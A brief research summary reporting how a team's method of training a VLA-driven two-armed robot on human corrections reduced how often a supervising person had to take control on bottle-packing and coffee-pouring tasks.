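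Training on the corrections can reduce the helper's workload over time. Teegavarapu and colleagues had a person supervise two-armed robots, driven by a pretrained VLA, as they learned to put a bottle in a backpack pocket and to pour coffee beans. With a standard way of learning from the corrections, the person controlled the robot for 25.2% of the steps on the bottle task and 23.8% on the coffee task. With the team's own method, the person controlled it for 18.1% and 10.7% of the steps, and took over 17 times on the bottle task instead of 36.
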